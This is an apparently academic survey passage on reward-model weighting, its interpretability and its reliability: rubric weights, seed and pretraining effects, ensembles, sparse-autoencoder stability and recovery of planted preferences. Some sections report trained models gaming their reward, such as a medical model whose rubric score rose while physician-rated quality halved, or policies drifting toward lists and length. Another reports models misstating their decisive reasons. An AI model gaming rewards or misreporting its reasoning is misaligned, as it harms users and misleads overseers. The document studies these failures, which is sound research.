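On the PointRubric test data, Fan and colleagues also compared equal weights with the benchmark's official weights and with learned weights. The official weights are 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. The learned weights come from a small network, trained on labelled data, that uses the judge's scores and the type of criterion to assign each criterion a positive weight. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the rewards ranked all the responses correctly. The RLVR² method converts the scores into pairwise wins and losses.

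| Treatment of scores | Mistral-7B, equal | Official | Learned | Qwen3.6-27B, equal | Official | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.82 | 75.82 | 76.20 | 81.57 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| Yes or no | 30.71 | 32.05 | 32.82 | 56.81 | 58.54 | 62.00 |
| Probability of yes | 74.47 | 74.47 | 75.05 | 81.38 | 80.42 | 81.96 |
| RLVR² | 70.63 | 70.25 | 72.17 | 78.69 | 79.08 | 79.08 |
| Clipped | 80.23 | 79.85 | 81.65 | 81.00 | 81.38 | 82.92 |

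Compared with equal weights, the official weights lowered accuracy in four of the ten settings, raised it in four and made no difference in two. Learned weights raised it in nine, with a median change of about one percentage point across the ten. Their largest gain, 5.2 points, came with yes-or-no verdicts, which often leave responses tied under equal weights. Some of that gain may come from breaking ties.

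Most of the differences are too small to rank the three schemes with confidence. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 521 prompts. On a set of that size, the largest loss from official weights is five prompts, and the only loss from learned weights is one prompt.

The results also depend on how the correct ranking is defined. In most of the study, the correct order depends on the number of satisfied criteria, which favours equal weights by construction. In this comparison, the correct order follows the official weighted totals, which should favour the official weights, yet those weights raised accuracy by only about 0.1 points on average. Fan and colleagues attribute this small gain to the score gaps, which prevent a criterion's stated importance from having its intended effect. The flat maximum could also contribute, since weights of 3 and 1 may order most sets of responses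 much as equal weights do.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Criteria Matter* that criteria need unequal weights. In one of their examples, a response that names the wrong capital of France beats one that correctly names Paris, because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In another, three overlapping criteria all reward the same recommendation, and the response that makes it beats a more informative one. Equal weights on overlapping criteria can therefore weight qualities unequally, because a quality counts once for every criterion that describes it.

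They ask a language model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair of criteria and in both orders. They assign each clear answer a fixed ratio, such as two to one, and compute the weights that best fit all the comparisons. On six benchmarks that label the better of two responses, these weights picked the labelled response 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. When a language model assigned numerical weights directly, accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.8 points.

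Yang and colleagues found that accuracy improved once the fixed ratio reached two, then stayed about the same as they raised it further. Knowing which criterion mattered more therefore helped, but benchmark accuracy could hardly show whether it mattered twice as much or several times as much.

A rival method in their comparison ignores importance and reduces the weights of criteria whose verdicts are correlated. It scored within 0.2 to 1.8 points of their method on every benchmark. A low weight in their method means that a criterion is unimportant, while in the rival method it means that the criterion repeats what others cover, so a reader needs to know which method produced the weights before interpreting them.

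During training, Fan and Yoon's method raises the weights of the kinds of criteria that the model currently fails most often and lowers the others. It limits these changes so that a desirable extra can't outweigh a comparable essential requirement. The order of these priority levels therefore reflects what the designers value, but the ratios between their weights depend partly on which mistakes the model was making.

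Small differences in accuracy can also matter more once a model trains on the reward. Yang and colleagues trained three language models with each set of weights and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The length-adjusted win rate of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with their own weights. Across the three models, their weights raised this win rate two to three times as much as equal weights did.

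Any weighted sum lets enough minor successes make up for a major failure, so better weights do not solve every problem. If an emergency referral has a weight of 10 and eleven routine reminders have a weight of 1 each, the reminders outweigh the referral. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this kind of substitution in models trained to answer medical questions. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on held-out criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0.

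Before training, the researchers had edited answers to 300 medical cases to see how the reward changed. Mentioning a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Edits like these measure effective influence directly, without running a regression or interpreting the nominal weights.

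The researchers attribute the loss to adding up the criteria rather than to the particular weights. When they grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that a group earned credit only if all its criteria were met, they recovered about a third of the loss. With such groups, no single number describes how much a criterion counts. In a group of three, meeting one criterion is worth a quarter of the group's weight on average if the response has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the other two, and the full weight if it is certain to meet both.

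### Reading one published table

Bravansky and colleagues list the ten largest of the 50 coefficients in their HH-RLHF model:

| Feature of the response | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Includes educational content | 0.283 |
| Implies a misunderstanding | −0.215 |
| Has clear, distinct sections | 0.206 |
| Provides detailed explanations and examples | 0.197 |
| Conveys a polite acknowledgment | 0.187 |
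| Focuses on human behaviour and nationality | −0.122 |
| Refers directly to external resources | −0.103 |
| Uses a direct and personal address | −0.097 |
| Uses parallel structure for clarity | 0.087 |
| Uses a first-person perspective | −0.079 |

These numbers need a unit but no margin of error when they only describe the fitted model's arithmetic. If the ratings are standardised and the regression is logistic, as in Go and colleagues' procedure, one more standard deviation of educational content multiplies the odds of a preference by 1.33. It also offsets a drop of 1.4 standard deviations in clear sections. Converting that ratio into rating points requires the standard deviation of each rating.

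Claims about the people who made the choices are less certain. For a standardised feature, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly √(2 × VIF/n), where n is the number of comparisons and VIF is the variance inflation factor, which measures overlap with the other features. This approximation assumes that most choices are fairly close and that the ratings of the two responses are unrelated. With 50 features describing the same text, a VIF of 5 is plausible. The next table shows how many standard errors separate each claim from no effect or no difference:

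| Claim | 5,000 comparisons | 20,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People favour educational content | 6.3 | 12.7 |
| People disfavour the first person | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Educational content counts more than clear sections | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Clear sections count more than detailed explanations | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A coefficient or a difference between coefficients must be about two standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the positive sign on educational content at either sample size, but its lead over clear sections is convincing only with the larger sample. The order of sections, explanations and polite acknowledgment is uncertain with both samples. If the errors in the coefficients are unrelated, the ratio of 1.4 has a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 1.7 with 20,000 comparisons, and from about 0.7 to 2.1 with 5,000.

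Readers also need the sample size because these are the ten largest of 50 estimates. With 2,000 comparisons and the same overlap, the ten largest estimates would typically fall between about 0.09 and 0.18 even if none of the 50 features had any effect. The model's accuracy of 68.1% shows that the features together predict choices, but not that each feature on the list does.

Even with unlimited comparisons, some differences between coefficients would hardly matter for prediction. Giving educational content and clear sections the same coefficient and refitting the rest would reduce the model's advantage in fit over guessing by less than 0.2%, as calculated with the range formula adapted to logistic regression. A slightly different set of features could therefore easily change which of the two ranks higher.

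The model for SHP shows how overlap between ratings affects what can be read from their coefficients. It has a coefficient of −0.172 for minimal detail and 0.170 for longer, more detailed answers, which are nearly opposite descriptions of one quality. Together they support the claim that people reward detail, much as Chen and colleagues found for length in chatbot answers, but not the claim that people separately penalise brevity and reward length by equal amounts. If the two ratings correlate at −0.9, moving all the weight to one of them would reduce the model's advantage over guessing by only about 1.5%. The near-equal sizes may come from the fitting method, since some penalties on large weights tend to divide weight evenly between near-duplicates.

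The sign of a coefficient can also mislead when features overlap. The coefficient of −0.103 on external resources applies to responses that are alike on the other 49 features, including detail and educational content. People may dislike being referred elsewhere, or answers with references may do well overall and only look worse once the model accounts for their educational content. The correlation between references and choices, without controlling for other features, would help distinguish these explanations.

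Judging the order and ratios of the coefficients would therefore require the standard deviations of the ratings, the number of comparisons, the type and strength of the penalty, and the correlations between features. The easiest addition would be a second column of coefficients from separate data. Like Go and colleagues, Bravansky and colleagues had already fitted pairs of models to separate subsets, but they compared only the scores.

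## Retraining experiments: the same data, different networks

Comparing coefficients fitted to separate data shows how much a reading depends on the sample of judgments. A retraining experiment keeps the judgments fixed and changes something unrelated to them, usually the random seed, which determines a network's initial parameters and the order in which it processes the training examples. Some experiments instead change the language model that a reward model starts from. In either case, differences between the resulting networks cannot come from the judges. Researchers compare the networks' accuracy, their scores on new responses, and their internal features and circuits. They do not compare raw parameters, because reordering or rescaling a network's units changes the parameters without changing any score.

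In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) use the term underspecification for cases where several models are equally accurate on familiar data but differ in other ways, such as how well they handle unfamiliar data. For example, most photographs show cars in cities and birds in nature, so a classifier can label them correctly from either the object or the background. Only an unusual picture, such as a bird in a street, reveals which one it uses. They cite a study by D'Amour and others in which networks that differed only in their random seeds performed alike on familiar data but very differently on unfamiliar data.

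### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, each with a different seed. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy on the same human preferences, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks included judging summaries of Reddit posts and judging replies in a dialogue with an assistant.

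The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on new comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues then gave pairs of models the same 16 answers and had each model choose the best one. Two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time.

| Task and model size (parameters) | Accuracy, with standard deviation across models | Same choice, different pretraining seeds | Same choice, shared pretraining seed |
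|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 45% | 70% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 39% | 65% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 40% | 57% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 41% | 62% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 41% | 58% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 44% | 55% |

Models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time, at every size and on both tasks, but the different choices were often still good. For the largest summary models, the chosen answer scored 1.78 points above an average answer when scored by the model that chose it. The advantage was 1.35 points, about three quarters as large, when scored by models with a different pretraining seed.

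When there were only two answers, these models agreed 78% of the time. If their scores are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77 between two models' scores for answers to the same prompt, which is also consistent with the three-quarters figure. For models with the same pretraining seed, the correlation is about 0.90. Both correlations are well below the 0.966 between the mirror-image composites with weights of 0.558 and 0.242, so these networks, despite their nearly equal accuracy, differ more than the two composites do.

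The pretraining seed mattered more than the seed for learning the preferences, even though pretraining involved no human judgments of responses. The pretraining seed also affected which texts each copy read, because pretraining stopped before completing one pass through the collection. The experiment therefore held the preference data constant, but not the pretraining data.

Later work found disagreement even between reward models that share almost all their parameters. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on about 50,000 preference pairs. They froze the network and trained ten reward heads on top of it, each a linear layer that turns the same 2,048 internal features into a score. On four benchmark datasets, the median variance of the ten scores for a single response was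 above 3, which corresponds to a standard deviation of at least 1.7 points. The difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses varied from head to head, so the heads differed by more than a constant offset.

Some of the disagreement between the heads is probably left over from their random starting values. The heads trained for about 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 with a variant of Adam, so no weight could have moved much more than 0.02. Random starting values in a layer of this size are commonly about that large. It is therefore doubtful that the heads learned meaningfully different preferences, as Banerjee and colleagues conclude.

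### Values inherited from the starting model

Developers usually choose the starting model for its performance. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that this choice also affects what the finished reward model favours. They studied ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

Their method has a reward model score every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study, Christian and several of the same colleagues had found that a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model favored variants of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across the ten models, the choice of starting model explained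 over a quarter of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

Christian and colleagues measured such differences with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The lists contain agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships. They asked 27 versions of the question about the greatest thing and 27 of the question about the worst thing, then compared the median ranks of the agency and communion words.

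Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, which would not have happened if the models gave certain words high scores whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. They were also relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0.

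A second word list, for five moral values, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when it was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect the words themselves more than values.

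The language models showed the same split before reward-model training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to agency and communion words as answers. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, both in versions trained to follow instructions and in versions trained only to predict text. The researchers also treated the difference between two models' log-probabilities as the reward that would turn one model into the other. In all 21 comparisons between a Gemma 2 and a Llama 3 model, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally grew with model size.

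The ten public models also differed in size, training method and, in some cases, preference data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own pairs of reward models, one from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and data for both models in each pair. One pair used Skywork, a set of about 77,000 preferences, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from a separate collection.

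In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start. The Gemma-based model gradually ranked agency words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama-based model did the same with communion words such as "families". But the ranks settled about a third of the way through training, before the gap had closed. Across the other runs, the source of the data had little effect on the gap, but more data narrowed it. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more.

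That estimate does not hold for every starting model or training method. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and their gap from the Llama-based models remained at the largest amount of data. A pair of public Llama- and Gemma-based models also showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Their training method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too. The researchers kept the seeds fixed in the controlled runs, so those runs do not show how much the gap would vary with the seed.

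When a linear model is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, its starting weights can still affect its final ones. Suppose two standardised attributes correlate at 0.8. Small adjustments then correct an error in the sum of the two weights nine times as fast as an error in their difference, because the data have a variance of 1.8 along the sum direction and 0.2 along the difference direction. By the time training has removed 99% of the initial error in the sum, about 60% of the initial error in the difference remains. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, training never changes the weights in that direction.

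Something similar may happen in reward models, though Christian and colleagues do not settle the mechanism. People who compare chatbot answers rarely choose between one-word replies such as "Freedom" and "Love". Where the comparisons provide little evidence, a reward model's scores can stay close to the tendencies of its starting model. The early plateau in the Skywork runs would fit this explanation.

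A reward model's scores therefore reflect both the judges' preferences and leanings from earlier training, which come from the texts and choices of whoever built the starting model. If a model scores "freedom" above "love", that may not be evidence that the judges prefer freedom. Training another starting model on the same data is a direct way to check, and the one-word test needs no access to the network's parameters.

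### When near ties stop being harmless

When two attributes correlate at 0.8, a composite that weights them 0.558 and 0.242 and one with the weights swapped order about 92% of random pairs of responses the same way. If a developer uses one composite to choose the best of many existing responses, the average gain in standardised score under the other is about 97% as large, regardless of how many responses there are. The near tie between the composites is harmless here because the developer is choosing among responses like those in the data.

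Suppose a system can produce any response, but has ten points of effort to divide between the two attributes, and each point adds one point of quality.

| Points on the two attributes | Score with weights 0.558 and 0.242 | Score with weights 0.242 and 0.558 | Score with equal weights of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 5.58 | 2.42 | 4.0 |
| 5 and 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0 and 10 | 2.42 | 5.58 | 4.0 |

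A system that maximises the first composite puts all its effort into the first attribute, and one that maximises the mirror-image composite puts all its effort into the second. If the mirror-image weights are the true ones, maximising the first composite achieves only 43% of the attainable score. If the true weights are equal, maximising the first composite loses nothing, because every division of effort is worth the same.

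A fixed budget with constant returns is an extreme case, where even weights of 0.41 and 0.39 would send all the effort to one attribute. If returns diminish so that the possible responses lie on a quarter circle, like the options McClelland studied, maximising the first composite gives 9.2 and 4.0 points. That response scores 73% of the maximum possible on the mirror-image composite. Good qualities go together in the population, but in both cases optimisation selects from options where more of one quality means less of the other.

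The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can prevent this, depending on the responses that the starting model produces. Suppose their attributes are normally distributed with correlation matrix R. By the formula for penalised optimisation, training multiplies the density of each response by e^(w′x/β), where w lists the weights and x the attributes. The result is another normal distribution with the same spread, whose average has moved by

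Rw/β.

The table shows these changes for β = 1, with the first attribute's change listed first:

| Correlation in the starting model's responses | Changes with weights 0.558 and 0.242 | Changes with weights 0.242 and 0.558 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.75, +0.69 | +0.69, +0.75 |
| 0 | +0.56, +0.24 | +0.24, +0.56 |
| −0.8 | +0.36, −0.20 | −0.20, +0.36 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the two rewards produce nearly the same system, although their weights rank the attributes in opposite order. At −0.8, training on the first reward lowers the second attribute, even though that attribute has a positive weight. Which attributes training raises therefore depends on how they vary together in the system's own responses, which may differ from the responses that people judged. The correlation can also change during training, for example once the system has made the easy improvements that raise both attributes.

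Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove a more general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They measure the harm by regret, the gap between the trained system's true reward and the best achievable. A sufficiently small average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error level, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model meets that level and optimising it still leads to high regret. Similar problems remain with a drift penalty.

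Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points and scores the rest correctly. The model's average error is only 0.001 points. If all responses would otherwise get equal rewards, a system optimised without a penalty gives the harmful response every time. With a penalty of β = 1, the odds of that response rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and it makes up 69% of the trained system's responses. With β = 2, the factor is e⁵, about 148, and the share is 1.5%. The penalty protects against an overrated response only if the error is small compared with β ln(1/p), where p is the response's probability before training.

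Disagreement between real reward models grows in a similar way. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarizer on one of their reward models, the models' rankings of its summaries agreed less and less as training went on and the summarizer became specific to that reward model. Agreement fell fastest with a weak drift penalty and between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

### Combining several reward models

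One remedy is to combine several reward models into an ensemble, so that a response has to score well with all or most of them. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five models at a time and tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Preference data determine a model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and a median or minimum is meaningless if every model has a different zero point. They therefore added a small penalty during training that kept the sum of the two scores in each pair of responses close to zero.

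A larger reward model then scored the results. For the largest summary models, when a single reward model selected the best of 64 summaries, the larger model rated that summary above the starting system's output for 85.3% of prompts. Selecting by the mean score of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared a pretraining seed and to 90.0% when their pretraining seeds differed.

The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. With a moderate drift penalty, the larger model gave the trained summary writers average scores between −0.37 and −0.40. Making the penalty ten times weaker allowed harder optimisation and lowered the average score to −1.78 with single reward models, −1.31 with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining seed, and −0.82 with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds.

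Banerjee and colleagues instead make the drift penalty stronger for responses on which the reward heads disagree. In a simulation with three options and noisy estimates of their rewards, ordinary optimisation did worse than random choice 39% of the time. Taking the noise into account reduced this to 0.15%. They also trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, 80 times with each method. The share of runs that ended below the starting model fell from 29% to 5%, while the average reward stayed about the same. However, the heads' variance was usually above 3, which made the new penalty several times stronger overall, so some of the improvement may come from keeping the model closer to its starting point. A comparison with an equally strong ordinary penalty would separate the two effects.

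Both methods rely on reward models disagreeing where they are wrong, but Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that all members of an ensemble shared. Dialogue systems trained on the helpfulness rewards began to answer in lists. For three of the five reward models and for the ensemble, about half the answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries grew to twice their original length and copied longer passages from the posts they summarized. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

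Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned the judges' priorities. A coefficient for lists might be positive in all 25 models and vary little between them, yet still greatly overstate how much people want lists. Retraining with new seeds reveals only the differences due to chance, not errors that the data, architecture or training method produces every time.

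### Features that change with the seed

The tools researchers use to look inside networks add another source of variation, because their results can also depend on the random seed. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, which supplied the features for Zhang and colleagues' reward weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) repeatedly trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model, using the same texts in the same order and changing only the seed.

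Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two autoencoders one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both where the autoencoder reads the activity and where it reconstructs it. About 33,000 features were compared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 42% were shared. The share was 30% for Llama 3 8B, with an autoencoder four times as large. When they trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model from different random seeds, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

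Many of the features that appeared only once were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted when it would be active. Its counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. A clear description therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature would reappear if the autoencoder were retrained.

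Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the autoencoders have more in common than such counts suggest. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 30% and 42%, because the language models and autoencoder sizes differ and because Gerasimov and colleagues matched only the directions used for reconstruction.

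Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction of the network's activity and the network's predictions of the next word much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings, while unstable ones more often responded to surface details such as capital letters, punctuation or parts of words.

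Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of the network's activity in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They also recovered structure in the region containing the other 20, but divided it differently each time, and a feature from that region reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

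If a reward model puts weights on autoencoder features, the weight on a stable feature can at least be compared with the weight on its counterpart in another run. For unstable features, the contribution of the whole region may be reproducible even if the individual weights are not, as with the blocks of correlated attributes discussed earlier. None of these studies tested this by retraining an autoencoder-based reward model.

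More training reduces the instability but does not remove it. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the network's activity less accurately. Combining the most reproducible features from several runs produced a more stable autoencoder with nearly the original accuracy.

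Stability also helped show whether features reflected what a network had learned, which description scores did not reliably do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random parameters, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well.

These experiments kept the language model fixed and retrained only the autoencoder, so they don't show whether separately trained language models develop the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Wang and others, who found corresponding features in language models with different architectures. Some features may therefore recur across language models, but two reward models with similar scores may still weight them differently.

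### Several explanations of one network

An explanation of a network's behaviour can be ambiguous even without retraining. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks so small that they could test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

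They tested the two main ways of explaining such a network. In the first, researchers find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what each unit in it computes. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. In the second, researchers start with a possible algorithm and look for units that correspond to its steps. They test the match by changing a step in the algorithm and the corresponding units in the network, then checking that both give the same output. Several algorithms passed this test perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several places in the network.

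Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Any explanation that works is enough for someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but finding out which quantities it actually computes, as someone trying to read its values must, requires stricter tests or several kinds of evidence. Their networks were tiny and computed simple logical functions, so the results do not show how common such ambiguity is in language models.

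Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on questions that required an intermediate step. For example, to answer "Scar" to one question about *The Lion King*, the model first had to identify Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the activity recorded when the model answered a question about the intermediate step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then favoured the intermediate answer, such as Simba, over the final one. Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

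Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In the *Lion King* case, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. Some groups contained two subsets that shared no neurons, either of which changed the answer alone. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Two researchers who each found a different one of these subsets could have attributed the same answer to entirely different neurons.

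A strong effect from switching neurons off doesn't show what they represent, either. In a separate test on capital-city questions, switching off 12 selected neurons reduced Qwen's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so the model depended on them even though they carried no detectable information about the particular city.

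Alternative subsets were more common when the model's initial preference for the correct answer was weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13). Yavuz treats this result as exploratory, having chosen the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results.

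## Tests in which the true priorities were known in advance

A model's choices often cannot show which of two conflicting accounts of its priorities is wrong. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares the attribute that language models name as decisive for a choice with the one that a statistical model fitted to their choices identifies as decisive. The statistical model predicted new choices well, but the two attributes matched only 61% of the time. Some mismatches were close calls. In the rest, the language models may have misreported their reasons, or the fitted weights may have been wrong.

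Experimenters can check whether learned weights reveal the true priorities by setting those priorities themselves. They choose the weights or the reward, have a simulated judge or a language model act on them, and test whether an analyst can recover them from the behaviour. They can then measure separately how well the recovered weights predict new choices and how close they are to the ones the experimenters chose.

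### Simulated judges with known weights

The two results can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a simulated judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, both standardised. An analyst estimates the weights from 100 of the judge's choices between random pairs of responses. The table shows roughly what to expect.

| Correlation between the attributes | New pairs ranked as the planted weights rank them | Chance of getting the order of the weights wrong | Choices needed for a difference of two standard errors |
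|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95% | 21% | 610 |
| 0 | 94% | 4% | 120 |
| −0.8 | 92% | 1% | 70 |

The analyst predicts best when the attributes have a correlation of 0.8, but then has a one-in-five chance of wrongly concluding that harmlessness matters more. When the attributes conflict, the analyst predicts slightly less well but almost always gets the order of the weights right.

Recovery also gets harder as the number of weights grows. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) fits utility functions with one to nine parameters to the behaviour of 73 people, and tests each version on artificial data with known parameters. The correlation between true and recovered parameters was 0.97 with one parameter and 0.44 with nine. The version that best described the participants, by a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, had seven parameters, but these could not be read with confidence.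 Their recovery correlation was 0.63, which means the estimates shared only about 40% of their variance with the true values. Some parameters were recovered less accurately than others.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated user a weight of +1 (like) or −1 (dislike) for each of 13 features of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs. A reward model learned its own features from 60,829 training examples ranked by simulated raters. It then adapted to each of 500 new users from ten of that user's choices, and correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. The model's weights apply to the features it learned, so they can't be matched directly to the assigned weights.

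A model can predict 70% of a user's choices and still be wrong about many of the things the user likes. Suppose an analyst knew the 13 features, and they were independent and varied equally. The analyst could use a simple estimate of each feature's weight, the average amount by which the chosen response exceeded the rejected one on that feature over the ten choices. These weights would also predict about 70% of new choices, but about three of the 13 would have the wrong sign. With 30 choices, accuracy would rise to about 79%, and one or two signs would still be wrong. Real features also differ in how much they vary, which makes the task harder.

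Most of these simulations are best cases, because the judges follow the same formula that the analyst fits. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), for example, each simulated annotator has six weights on moral concerns such as care and loyalty, and makes 20 choices according to the Bradley–Terry model. The annotators then vote according to their estimated weights, so errors in the estimates affect the outcome. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compares learned with true weights under four different models of how judges respond, using 40 runs to average out chance. This is a more useful check for studies of real people, whose errors may not follow the logistic curve.

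### Weights planted in a language model

Fine-tuning can teach a language model preference weights without stating them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) assigned five random weights between −100 and 100 to each of 100 invented decision makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated the weights from these choices using logistic regression.

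The estimated weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. If the attributes varied independently, weights this similar would rank about 82% to 84% of random pairs of options the same way. Part of the gap comes from having only 50 choices per character. But even the simple averaging method would recover five independent weights with a cosine similarity of about 0.94 from 50 error-free choices, so the models probably had not fully adopted the planted weights.

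Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, in separate conversations where they could not see their earlier choices. These reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from choices. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports were almost unrelated to those weights, at 0.10 and −0.01. The planted weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense. After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Asking a model about its weights can therefore provide real information, but if the model has not been trained to report them, its answers are a poor substitute for estimates from choices.

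### Rebuilding a known reward from behaviour

Researchers can also test inverse reinforcement learning by training a language model on a known reward and trying to reconstruct that reward from the model's responses. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a contrastive method in which a network receives one response from the trained model and four from the model before training, and learns to pick out the trained model's response. The method relies on the fact that training on a reward makes high-reward responses more likely.

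Beigi and colleagues tested this on five public reward models, with Llama 2 7B as the starting model. The reconstructed and true rewards had rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89 (the abstract gives the highest), and they ranked pairs of responses the same way in 84% to 88% of cases. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.89. When they trained a new language model on each reconstructed reward, its responses won 46% to 49% of comparisons against the original trained model's, so the two models behaved much alike.

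These results concern total scores, not the weights behind them. When attributes overlap, a reconstruction can ignore one of them entirely and still reach a rank correlation as high as 0.89. The method may have recovered the weights much better than such a reconstruction would, but the correlation cannot establish that.

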